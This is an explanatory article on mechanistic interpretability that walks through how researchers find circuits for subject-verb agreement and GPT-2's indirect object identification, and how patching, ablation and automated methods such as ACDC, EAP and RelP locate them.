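# How circuit analysis explains what language models do with language, and where it needs people

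## What is a circuit in a language model?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Developers train it by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions on a very large body of text. They don't program in the rules of grammar, but after "The keys to the cabinet" a good model gives "are" a much higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular.

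Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computation inside a model produces its behaviour. Researchers usually explain a behaviour by identifying its circuit, which is the subset of the model's internal parts, and the connections between them, that produces it. Subject-verb agreement is one of the field's oldest test cases. The rule is easy to state, but simple word statistics cannot capture it because any amount of text can separate a subject from its verb.

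### One sentence inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "The keys to the cabinet" becomes five tokens, one per word. The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Pythia-1b, a small open model, each vector has 2,048 entries. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) examines this model on sentences with phrases like "the keys to the cabinet".

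The five vectors pass through a stack of layers, 16 of them in Pythia-1b. Each layer adds something to the vector at each position. The running sum at a position is the residual stream, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write as:

stream after this layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can take out or replace one contribution and see what happens to the prediction.

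Attention heads and MLPs add information to the stream. An attention head copies information from earlier positions to a later one. At "cabinet", a head computes a weight for each of the five positions, and the weights sum to one. It then adds to the stream the weighted sum of the information it extracts from those positions. A head that puts most of its weight on "keys" can therefore bring information about "keys" to "cabinet". Pythia-1b has eight heads in each layer.

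An MLP works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, 8,192 per layer in Pythia-1b. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the stream at its position, then adds a fixed vector scaled by its activation to the stream there. A neuron that is active for plural nouns might be active at "keys", but it cannot send anything to the position of "cabinet" by itself.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The prediction of "are" comes from the vector at "cabinet", but the evidence for a plural entered three positions earlier. Any circuit for this sentence must do at least the three things Yao and colleagues list: register the number of the subject, move that information to the position where the prediction happens, and raise the score of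 the matching verb form.

### Swapping and removing parts

To find the parts that do this, researchers start from a minimal pair, two inputs that differ only in the property under study. Here the pair is "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". They measure the difference between the log probabilities of the two verb forms, log p(are) − log p(is), which should be positive after "keys" and negative after "key". Yao and colleagues count a pair as correct only if both signs are right. Very early in training, their models gave the singular verb the higher probability whatever the subject was, so scoring each sentence separately would have marked half of them correct. By the end of training, the average gap in Pythia-1b was 3.48 in favour of the right form, a probability ratio of about 32 if the logarithm is natural.

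Activation patching uses the pair to test a component. Suppose, for illustration, that the gap is +3 after "keys" and −3 after "key".

1. Run the model on "The key to the cabinet" and save the output of every component.
2. Run it on "The keys to the cabinet", but replace the output of one head at "cabinet" with the saved one.
3. Let the rest of the computation proceed as normal and measure the gap again.

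*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) defines the component's effect as the measure in the altered run minus the measure in the normal run. If the gap falls from +3 to 0, the effect is −3, and this one head accounts for half of the difference between the two sentences. Yao and colleagues call that fraction the head's sufficiency. If the gap stays at +3, either the head does not carry number or other components carry it as well. Testing each component takes a separate run, so large searches usually begin with a quicker estimate from gradients.

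Ablation removes a component's contribution, most crudely by setting its activity to zero. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) point out that zero is an arbitrary value. Later parts of the model may depend on a head's average output as if it were constant, in which case zeroing the head disrupts more than the researcher intended. Zeroing also gave noisy results in their experiments. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the activity with its average over a reference set of sentences.

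We can average a head's output at "cabinet" over many sentences of the same shape, half with singular subjects and half with plural. The average keeps what the sentences have in common, such as the information that a subject came earlier, but the subject's number cancels out. This requires a balanced reference set, since an average over plural subjects alone would still encode a plural subject.

A third option is to swap in the activity from the other sentence of the pair, which is activation patching again. If a component carries all of the number information, mean ablation should bring the gap from +3 to about 0, because the model then has no basis for choosing either form. Swapping should bring the gap to −3, the value for "key".

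### When is a set of parts a circuit?

Arora and colleagues define a circuit as a small subgraph of the model's computation. Its nodes are units such as neurons, and its edges are the causal influences between them. They count the same neuron at the words "keys" and "cabinet" as two nodes, because it may matter at one position and be inactive at the other.

To see what a proposed circuit does alone, a researcher mean-ablates everything outside it. Faithfulness is then the share of the model's behaviour that remains:

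faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything ablated) / (whole model − everything ablated)

If the gap for "The keys to the cabinet" is 3 in the whole model, 0 with everything ablated and 2.4 with only the circuit running, faithfulness is 0.8. Completeness uses the same fraction for the opposite experiment, in which the researcher ablates the circuit and leaves the rest of the model running. If a gap of 0.3 remains, completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. (The name is awkward, as a lower score means a more complete circuit.)

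The second test, completeness, can catch backup components that the first, faithfulness, misses. If two heads both carry the plural from "keys" to "cabinet" and either is enough, a circuit with only one of them can be almost perfectly faithful. If that circuit is ablated, though, the model still produces "are" through the other head, so the completeness score is bad. Wang and colleagues found a case like this in GPT-2, where some heads take over a job only once the heads that normally do it are gone. They also required minimality, meaning that the circuit contains no irrelevant parts. Without this requirement, the whole model would pass both tests.

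Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. The scores also depend on the layer where measurement starts. Marks and colleagues excluded the first layers from their measurements because components there tend to respond to particular words, and a circuit found on sentences about keys would not be expected to include the components for "secretaries".

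### Neurons or learned features

Heads and neurons are the parts the architecture supplies, but they may be poor units for an explanation. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated things. If a neuron is active for both plural nouns and legal citations, finding it in the agreement circuit explains little. A common hypothesis, superposition, is that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues treat this as unproven for large language models, and they cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

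Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to get better units. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that researchers train on the model's activity. It rewrites each activity vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

activity ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …, with nearly all of the f's equal to zero

Each v is a feature, a direction in the model's activity that tends to respond to one pattern. Ideally, one feature is active at "keys" and other plural subjects and almost nowhere else. A transcoder is similar to an autoencoder, but it takes the input of an MLP and predicts the output. This makes it useful for tracing circuits, because it approximates how the MLP produces a plural feature from its input, whereas an autoencoder can show only that the feature is active after the MLP has run.

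Early evidence clearly favoured features over neurons. For subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small model, Marks and colleagues needed fewer than 100 feature nodes to explain most of the behaviour, but about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. Crowdworkers also rated the features easier to interpret. However, the dictionary failed to reconstruct 1–15% of the variance in the model's activity, which was left as an error term.

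Arora and colleagues have since removed much of this advantage. In earlier comparisons, "neurons" usually meant the coordinates of a layer's output. Arora and colleagues instead used the units inside the MLP, where the nonlinear step acts on each one separately, and this change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. When they also used a better method to rank the units, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on agreement. Neurons also need no extra training and leave no error term, so small size is no longer a good reason to prefer features. Readability may still be a reason, but the crowdworkers compared features with layer-output coordinates, so their ratings don't show whether features are more readable than the units inside the MLP.

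### Why reading number out of a model is not enough

An easier way to look for grammatical number is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict whether the subject was singular or plural from the model's activity at "cabinet" in many sentences. If the probe is accurate on new sentences, that activity contains information about the subject's number.

Even if a probe can read the number of the subject from a model's activity, the model doesn't necessarily use that information. The probe may have learned to work out the number from indirect traces, which is a greater concern with more complex probes. Even when the activity clearly contains the number, the later layers may use something else to produce "are". The probe's accuracy would be the same whether or not those layers use the number.

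Comparisons across models suggest that the worry is more than theoretical. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, trained three kinds of syntax probe on 32 models and found that the probes' accuracy did not predict how well the same models did on BLiMP, a benchmark of minimal pairs covering many points of English grammar. Their probes recovered sentence structure, not number, so this is indirect evidence about agreement. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers and found a similar mismatch. Probing succeeds about equally often for all kinds of grammatical phenomena, while the models' performance varies a good deal from one kind to another. Only 19% of the work they reviewed used interventions.

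An intervention changes the activity and measures the output, so it directly tests whether the model uses the information. A probe can identify what to change. The researcher takes the direction in the activity from which the probe reads grammatical number, deletes it at "cabinet", and checks whether "are" is still the more likely verb. If it isn't, the deleted information mattered, provided that the deletion did not damage anything else. If it is, the result is harder to interpret, because a second copy of the information elsewhere could have preserved the behaviour.

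### From number units to circuits

Researchers were intervening on language models to study subject-verb agreement before transformers became the standard architecture. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) studied an LSTM, an older type of network that processes one word at a time and carries a memory forward. The researchers set each of its 1,300 units to zero in turn, and two stood out. Without unit 776, accuracy on sentences like "the boys near the car greet" fell from 92% to 48%, about what guessing would give. Unit 988 did the same job for singular subjects. Without it, accuracy fell from 87% to 54% when a plural noun came between the subject and the verb. Removing either unit made little difference when the verb directly followed its subject.

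A classifier could also read number information from the rest of the network. But at the second noun this information switched to that noun's number, so for "the boys near the car" it indicated a singular verb instead of a plural one. A third unit, 1150, was active from the subject until the verb, and its connections to the two number units kept new input from changing what they had stored. These three units, with known connections and different roles, already form a small circuit.

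Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, studied the question in transformers using causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics. They first measured the total effect of changing the subject from singular to plural. Then they left the sentence unchanged and set a single neuron to the value it would have had after the change, which is the same technique as activation patching.

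In GPT-2, the neurons' effects kept growing towards the top layers when the verb came right after the subject. When even one adverb separated the two words, the effects peaked at the bottom and again in the upper-middle layers, then dropped to nothing. The researchers took these two patterns as a sign of two mechanisms. The study could not show how information travels from the subject to the verb. It tested neurons one at a time, and the same analysis gave no consistent results for attention heads, the only parts of the model that move information between positions.

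### The stages of an analysis

Later work looks for the parts and the route together, and it goes through roughly the same stages each time:

1. Choose the operation, such as agreement across a phrase like "to the cabinet".
2. Write contrasting inputs. Yao and colleagues generated 400 minimal pairs for finding the circuit and kept separate ones for evaluating it.
3. Localise: find the components whose patching or ablation changes the verb.
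4. Label: state in words what each component does, for example "active on plural subjects".
5. Test whether the circuit is faithful and complete, and whether the labels hold up on new sentences.

The order can vary. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output and labelled one group of heads before searching for the heads that fed into it.

Each stage of circuit analysis may need people to a different degree, and how much one stage needs them can depend on the work done at another. The search by Lakretz and colleagues was almost entirely mechanical, but it found the singular unit only on sentences they had constructed for the purpose. On a test set of natural sentences, removing that unit reduced accuracy by less than ten points.

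## How does GPT-2 work out who receives something?

GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues called this task indirect object identification because "Mary" is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. Their 2022 account of how the model does it is still the standard example of a circuit that people worked out by hand.

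A short procedure is enough to get the right answer:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes and roughly follows this procedure. In the table, "9.6" means head 6 in layer 9, with both counted from zero. A head "attends to" the word that gets most of its weight.

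| Class | Heads | Position | Attends to | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | that the word before "went" was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | that the name is a repeat, and where it was before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | the same, by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" | a signal that steers later heads away from "John" |
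| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | a higher score for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | a lower score for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | varies | mostly a higher score for "Mary" once the name movers are gone |

(The S stands for "subject", here John.)

### Choosing the sentences

Wang and colleagues wrote 15 templates and filled them with English first names and common words for places and objects. Each of these words was a single token, so that positions lined up within a template. They measured the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John", which equals the difference in log probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences, this gap averaged 3.56, and "Mary" scored higher in 99.3% of them.

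Wang and colleagues wrote contrasting sentences with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". Swapping the two names in the original sentence would have given a minimal pair, but both sentences would still have contained a repeated name. With three different names, the model's activity carries no information about a repeat. Wang and colleagues also used these sentences for mean ablation, averaging within each template so that every position kept its grammatical role.

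### Which heads produce "Mary"?

The search began at the output. Ordinary activation patching does not separate heads that raise the score of "Mary" directly from heads that act through later heads. To separate them, Wang and colleagues developed path patching, which tests the influence of one head, the sender, on one later part of the model, the receiver:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on the three-name sentence, and save the output of every head.
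2. Run the original sentence again, but give the sender its output from the three-name sentence. Hold all other heads at their original outputs and let the MLPs recompute. Save the input that now arrives at the receiver.
3. Run the original sentence a last time with the saved input at the receiver, and let everything after it proceed as normal.

The change in the gap measures the effect of that one path. When the receiver was the end of the residual stream, only a few heads mattered. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the gap a lot, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports new patching results that agree for four of these heads. Head 9.9 has by far the largest positive effect, followed by 9.6 and 10.0, and 10.7 has a strong negative effect.

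Path patching finds the heads but does not show what they do. Wang and colleagues looked at the attention patterns and noticed that the three positive heads put an average weight of 0.59 on "Mary". They guessed that these heads copy whatever name they attend to, and tested this by projecting the heads' outputs onto the vocabulary.

This kind of projection is known as the logit lens. It applies the model's own last step to a vector h from an earlier layer, as if the model stopped there:

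probabilities = softmax(W · LN(h))

LN rescales the vector, W is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI agents on this and other circuits, credits the logit lens to the blogger nostalgebraist (2020). Because the residual stream is a sum, the logit lens also works on the output of a single head. Multiplying that output by the row of W for "Mary" shows roughly how much the head adds to the score of "Mary".

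For the three heads, attention to a name and the score for that name had a correlation above 0.81. Wang and colleagues also computed what each head would write if it attended only to one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is good evidence for the label "name mover" because it tests copying separately from the sentences they used to find the heads. The method works less well for early heads, whose output may matter only to other heads and may look meaningless as a list of words.

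Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names, but they lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated that this might help the model hedge against confident mistakes. *Copy Suppression* (2023) later gave a more general explanation: when the model is about to predict a word that appeared earlier in the text, these heads lower that word's score. That would make them part of how GPT-2 handles repetition in general.

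### Why "Mary" and not "John"?

The name movers could copy either name, so something must direct their attention to "Mary". A head's attention depends on a query, computed at the position that receives information ("to"), and on keys, computed at the positions it can attend to. Wang and colleagues looked only at the queries because they reasoned that "Mary" comes so early in the sentence that its key probably contains little task-specific information.

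Path patching into the name movers' queries identified the four S-inhibition heads. When the researchers patched all four, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". These heads are easy to miss because each has a small effect alone. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) found that a fast automated method undervalues them when it has to return a small circuit, though a hybrid method recovered all four.

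The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John". Wang and colleagues conjectured that they pass on two things, namely which name to avoid (the token signal) and which position to avoid (the position signal). To separate the two, they built six sets of sentences in which the position signal was either right or reversed, and the token signal was right, unrelated or reversed. They then patched the heads' outputs from each set into the original sentences. A simple sum predicted the results with an average error of 7% of the normal gap:

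gap ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token

Each signal counts as 1 when right and −1 when reversed, and an unrelated token signal counts as 0. With random names but the right positions, the formula gives 2.31, and the measured gap was 2.45. With both signals reversed, it gives −3.30, and the model preferred "John" by 3.16. Position therefore matters more than the name, which the three-step procedure does not suggest.

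Wang and colleagues could not say exactly what "position" means here, but they expected it to be mostly the distance between the two mentions of "John", since adding words before the sentence made no difference. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that the signal encodes something simpler, namely whether the repeated name came before or after the "and" in "Mary and John". The researchers changed the names and nearly everything else in the sentence but kept that order. They then patched activity from the altered sentences into the two layers with the main induction heads, and this preserved 93% of the gap. The two signals are well enough established that *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses them as known variables for a method to find.

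### How does the model detect the repeat?

The S-inhibition heads do not attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from other heads. Wang and colleagues used path patching to find which heads affect the information that the S-inhibition heads copy from the second "John", and found four. Two of them attend to the first "John", and Wang and colleagues called these duplicate-token heads. The other two attend to "went", the word after the first "John".

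Wang and colleagues recognised attention to "went" as the behaviour of induction heads, which researchers had described a year earlier. When a text contains A B and later A again, an induction head finds the B after the first A and raises B's score. It can find B only if an earlier head has recorded at B that the previous word was A. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for such earlier heads and, by path patching into the keys at "went", found the previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11.

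An induction head would normally make "went" more likely after the second "John", but in this circuit its output is a pointer to where "John" first occurred. Patching altered position information into the duplicate-token and induction heads had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads directly, while changing only the names had less than 8%. The labels also fit the heads' behavior on sequences of random tokens, where the two main heads of each class were among the strongest in the whole model for that attention pattern. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 had vaguer patterns, and Wang and colleagues included them as "fuzzy" members. They skipped some checks for lack of time and did not work out how the pointer is implemented.

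### Are the backup heads really backups?

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the gap fell by only 5%, although they had expected it to collapse. Other heads now raised the score of "Mary". They kept eight of these heads as backup name movers, using a cut-off of 2% that they called arbitrary. Four of the eight resemble name movers, two attend equally to both names, and two mostly follow "John". They suggested that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, had made the model robust to losing parts.

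Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that no backup heads switch on when the name movers are ablated. They varied the signal in name movers 9.6 and 9.9 by degrees, from its normal value (+1) through no preference between the names (0) to its value for the opposite answer (−1). A true backup head's contribution should stay flat until the signal is nearly gone and then rise. Instead, for seven of the ten later heads that this change could reach, the contribution rose in a straight line as soon as the signal dropped below normal. On this account, the heads already counteract the name movers in the intact model, and ablation only removes what they were counteracting. Head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers, had the steepest line. The other, 11.10, had a curved response that straightened once the researchers also controlled 10.7.

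Ten heads is a small sample. The extra points used to check each line lay between the fitted ones, so a gentle curve might fit just as well. The result is still evidence against a sudden takeover, at least for the seven heads.

### How much does the circuit explain?

Wang and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside the circuit except the MLPs, which reduced the gap from 3.56 to 3.10. They therefore put the circuit's faithfulness at 87%, a figure that depends on the type of ablation. Every head passed the minimality test, but some contributed only about 1% of the gap.

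Their completeness test is stricter than ablating the circuit once. It removes the same set of heads from the circuit and from the whole model, and the two gaps should stay close for any set. They stayed close for random sets and for whole classes, but a search for the worst case found sets that left a difference of up to 3.09, nearly the size of the original gap. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody could say what they had in common. A version with only 13 heads, which left out the backup, negative and fuzzy heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's gap. That made it more faithful than the published circuit, though it was less complete when whole classes were removed.

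The MLPs are the largest omission from the circuit. If the first MLP alone is ablated, the model favors the wrong name, and the same happens if all the others are ablated together. Wang and colleagues concentrated on attention heads because only heads move information between words, and they left the MLPs' role to later work.

An average gap can also hide what happens on individual sentences. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, compared the circuit with GPT-2 on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which GPT-2 got wrong. The circuit gave the same answer as GPT-2 on 99.3% of the prompts GPT-2 got right, but on only 14.2% of those it got wrong. The circuit answered most of that second group correctly. Adding 63 head-and-position combinations to the circuit raised agreement on GPT-2's errors to 75.1% and lowered it by 0.4 points on the other prompts.

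Wang and colleagues searched only the queries, which was reasonable for explaining why GPT-2 is usually right, but some of its errors involve the keys. Five heads in the first layer alter the key at the correct name, and changing only the name movers' keys at that position reproduced 35 of the 137 newly explained errors.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each sentence and found that GPT-2 uses two versions of the circuit, depending on which name comes first. Name mover 9.9 appears in both but receives different signals. When the recipient comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden", several heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that an automatic labeller described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the recipient comes first, the signals are more generic. Wang and colleagues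 averaged over both orders, which finds the shared heads but obscures this difference. Pythia-160m also does the task, but its circuits vary more with the wording than with the order of the names.

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-2 small gives the opposite answer more than 90% of the time when three heads at the last word take their outputs from a sentence with that answer. No pair of heads was enough in GPT-2 small, but two were enough in five retrained models of the same design. The number 26 therefore doesn't measure how many heads the choice of name depends on.

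### Is this grammar?

Completing the templates doesn't require a concept of an indirect object. Each template contains two names and repeats one of them, and the answer is always the other. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John got a drink from", the answer would still be "Mary", although she is now the giver, and the three-step procedure would work unchanged. Two of the 15 templates end in "said to" and involve no giving. An earlier workshop abstract by Wang and colleagues described the task as one "that requires logical reasoning", but the templates require little of it.

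Wang and colleagues found good evidence that repetition matters more than grammatical role. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice. The roles in the last clause stayed the same, but GPT-2 rated "John" more likely than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. The three-step procedure would discard both names when both are repeated, yet GPT-2 was still right in 77% of those cases, so it must use something else as well. A cleaner test would repeat only the recipient, as in "Mary was thirsty. When Mary came in, John gave a drink to". The procedure would produce "John" here, even though the grammar points to "Mary".

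A much simpler network can learn a stripped-down version of the task. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) reduced the task to short strings of names, with no verbs or grammatical roles. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example "John Mary Mary" followed by a separator and "John". A model with one layer, two attention heads and no MLPs solved this version perfectly.

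However, the study's design would also hide any role grammar plays. The contrasting sentences had the same structure as the originals, so any component that detects that a recipient comes next had nearly the same activity in both, and patching it would change little. The gap compares two names, so it does not show why the model expects a name at all. The circuit explains how GPT-2 chooses between "Mary" and "John" once the sentence calls for a person, but the grammar may be mostly in the part that the researchers held constant.

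There is also a linguistic reason to avoid the repeated name. "John gave a drink to John" is odd English if both are the same man, because a speaker would say "himself". The recipient therefore normally has to be someone other than the subject, and in every template the repeated name is the subject of the last clause. Detecting a repeat may be a simple way to apply this rule. Keeping track of who has already been mentioned is a linguistic operation even if it involves no grammatical roles.

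Later findings suggest that the model uses more of the sentence than the repeated name. The position signal depends on "and", which joins the two names into one phrase. Zhang and colleagues also found that the object matters. In the 137 errors they had recovered, they replaced the information that the added heads took from the object, such as "bone", with the information from "snack". This restored the right name in 107 cases, often through the S-inhibition heads. They could not tell which property of the word was responsible. It might be something about what people give each other, or only a statistical quirk of the word.

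## Which parts of the search can run without a person?

Wang and colleagues chose each patching experiment in GPT-2 themselves, looked at the result and decided what to patch next. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated this patching with a program called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), described in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). A person still has to choose the sentences, the metric and the units, such as whole heads or single neurons.

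### Removing connections one at a time

ACDC treats the model as a graph. The heads and MLPs are nodes, and an edge runs from each component to every later one that reads its output from the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges by the count in Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. For the agreement example, the search would go like this:

1. Start at the output, with every edge in place and "The keys to the cabinet" as the input.
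2. Take one edge into the current node and patch it, so that it carries the activity from "The key to the cabinet".
3. Measure how far the predictions now are from those of the intact model. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge patched for good. Otherwise restore it.
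5. Do the same for the other edges into this node, then move back towards the input.

Suppose τ is 0.05 and the divergence so far is 0.20. ACDC removes an edge if doing so raises the divergence to 0.22, but keeps it if the divergence would rise to 0.40. Since removed edges stay removed, the order in which ACDC tests them can affect the result. If two heads both carry the plural and either is enough, ACDC drops the one it reaches first and keeps the other. Conmy and colleagues found one case in which the order changed their results.

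ACDC's best result was on a number task, where GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. On the indirect-object task, it missed the negative name movers when the metric was the gap between the two names' scores. These heads lower the right answer's score, so removing one improves the metric and the head looks dispensable. When the metric was KL divergence, ACDC found these heads only at very small thresholds.

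### Estimating a patch from its slope

ACDC is slow because it runs the model separately for every edge. Attribution patching avoids this by estimating what each patch would do. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to edges under the name edge attribution patching, or EAP:

estimated effect = (activity on "key" − activity on "keys") · gradient

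The gradient, measured in the run on "keys", is how fast the metric changes as each number in the activity changes. Scoring every edge takes only two forward runs, one on each sentence, to get the activities, and one backward pass to get the gradients for all components at once.

For example, a head whose output has two entries might produce (2, 1) on "keys" and (−1, 2) on "key", and the gradient of the gap with respect to that output might be (0.8, 0.1). Changing "keys" to "key" shifts the output by (−3, 1), so the estimated effect on the gap is −3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.1 = −2.3. If the gap was 3, patching this head should reduce it to about 0.7. The program does the same calculation for every edge, ranks the edges by the absolute size of their estimated effects and keeps the top k.

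Syed and colleagues compared the rankings with three circuits that people had found by hand. EAP did better than ACDC overall, even though its estimates were poor. In a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates had an R² of only 0.27 with the effects of real patching and were about twice as large. A ranking can still be useful despite such errors, as long as the important edges come out near the top. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept improved the result further.

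### Why the estimate errs, and two repairs

A gradient gives the slope of a curve at one point, but a patch can move the activation far from that point. Suppose one neuron has an activation z of 2 on "keys" and 0 on "key". As z rises from 0, the gap rises by 3 per unit until z reaches 1, then stays flat at 3. Patching z from 2 to 0 lowers the gap from 3 to 0, an effect of −3. But the slope at z = 2 is zero, so the estimated effect is (0 − 2) × 0 = 0, and the program discards a neuron that carries all the number information.

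Integrated gradients replace the slope at the end point with the average slope along the path. At z = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, the slopes are 3, 3, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 1.2, so the estimate becomes −2 × 1.2 = −2.4. Finer steps bring it closer to −3.

Hanna and colleagues built this into EAP as EAP-IG, usually with five steps. They blend the input vectors for "key" and "keys" and recompute the model's internal activity from each blend. Marks and colleagues blend the activity of each component directly, which takes longer in deep models. Blending also makes the KL divergence usable as a metric. It doesn't work with plain attribution patching because the divergence is at its minimum in the unaltered run, so every gradient is zero.

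The repair made a large difference on agreement in GPT-2 small. The plain EAP circuit was completely unfaithful until it had 1,000 edges. At 100 and 200 edges, nothing remained after the researchers removed unconnected pieces. EAP had underrated the edge from the word vectors to the first MLP, which the other methods ranked highly. Little else works without that edge. Because a circuit can contain most of the right nodes and still fail in this way, Hanna and colleagues warn against judging it by its overlap with a reference circuit.

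EAP-IG does not fully replace patching. On the indirect-object task, with the gap as the metric, both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from real patching quickly passed 0.8.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces another repair, relevance patching (RelP). It treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a constant, fixed at its value for the current input. In the example, an activation of 2 goes with a gap of 3, so the constant is 1.5 and the estimate is −2 × 1.5 = −3. The estimate is exact here only because the activation on "key" is zero. RelP needs a single backward pass. On 100 pairs of indirect-object sentences, its scores for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large had a correlation of 0.956 with those from real patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching.

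RelP also holds the attention weights constant. Its estimate therefore leaves out any effect a component has by changing where a later head attends. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 work this way, so a search with RelP might underestimate their effect.

Better slopes don't help with joint effects. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) points out that two edges can each look unimportant but be essential together. It also reports that gradient noise partly averages out over many sentences but is a serious problem for a single one. With 1,000 edges, EAP-IG recovered about 65% of GPT-2 small's performance on the indirect-object sentences as a set, but less than 50% on average when it traced a separate circuit for each sentence.

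On multiple-choice astronomy questions, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 edges of Llama 3.2 1B, a quarter of the total, to do better than random choice. Wu and Barez noticed that a circuit traced on a paraphrase sometimes worked where the original failed, and developed a search that samples several candidates and keeps the best. On a broader set of such questions, this search found small circuits that the standard search had missed, recovering about 60% of the model's performance with 1.3% of the edges.

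### Does every sentence need the same layout?

Most of these programs give a head one score for the whole sentence, even though the head may matter at "cabinet" and do nothing useful at "the". Scoring each position separately is easy if the words line up across sentences, as they do within each template of Wang and colleagues. It's harder with "The keys to the cabinet" and "The old keys to the small wooden cabinet", where the fifth word is "cabinet" in one and "the" in the other.

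*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) extended EAP to treat each position separately. It aligned the sentences with a schema, a list of spans that play the same role in each example. For the two sentences above, the schema might contain the subject, the preposition and the second noun. A language model writes the schema and applies it to the data, so no person has to line up the words. The resulting circuits balanced size and faithfulness better than those of earlier methods.

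This automates part of the preparation as well as the search. But a schema already contains assumptions about how the sentence works. If it puts "old" and "keys" in one span, the program cannot detect that the two words play different roles.

### Graphs for a single prompt

An attribution graph shows which parts of the model contributed to its next word on one particular prompt, and how they influenced one another. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, build it as follows:

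1. Run the model and add up the scores of its five most likely next tokens. This sum is the target.
2. Compute each unit's contribution to the target, as its activation times the gradient of the target.
3. Drop every unit that contributes less than 0.5% of the target.
4. Compute how much each remaining unit contributes to each later one, and draw these contributions as edges.

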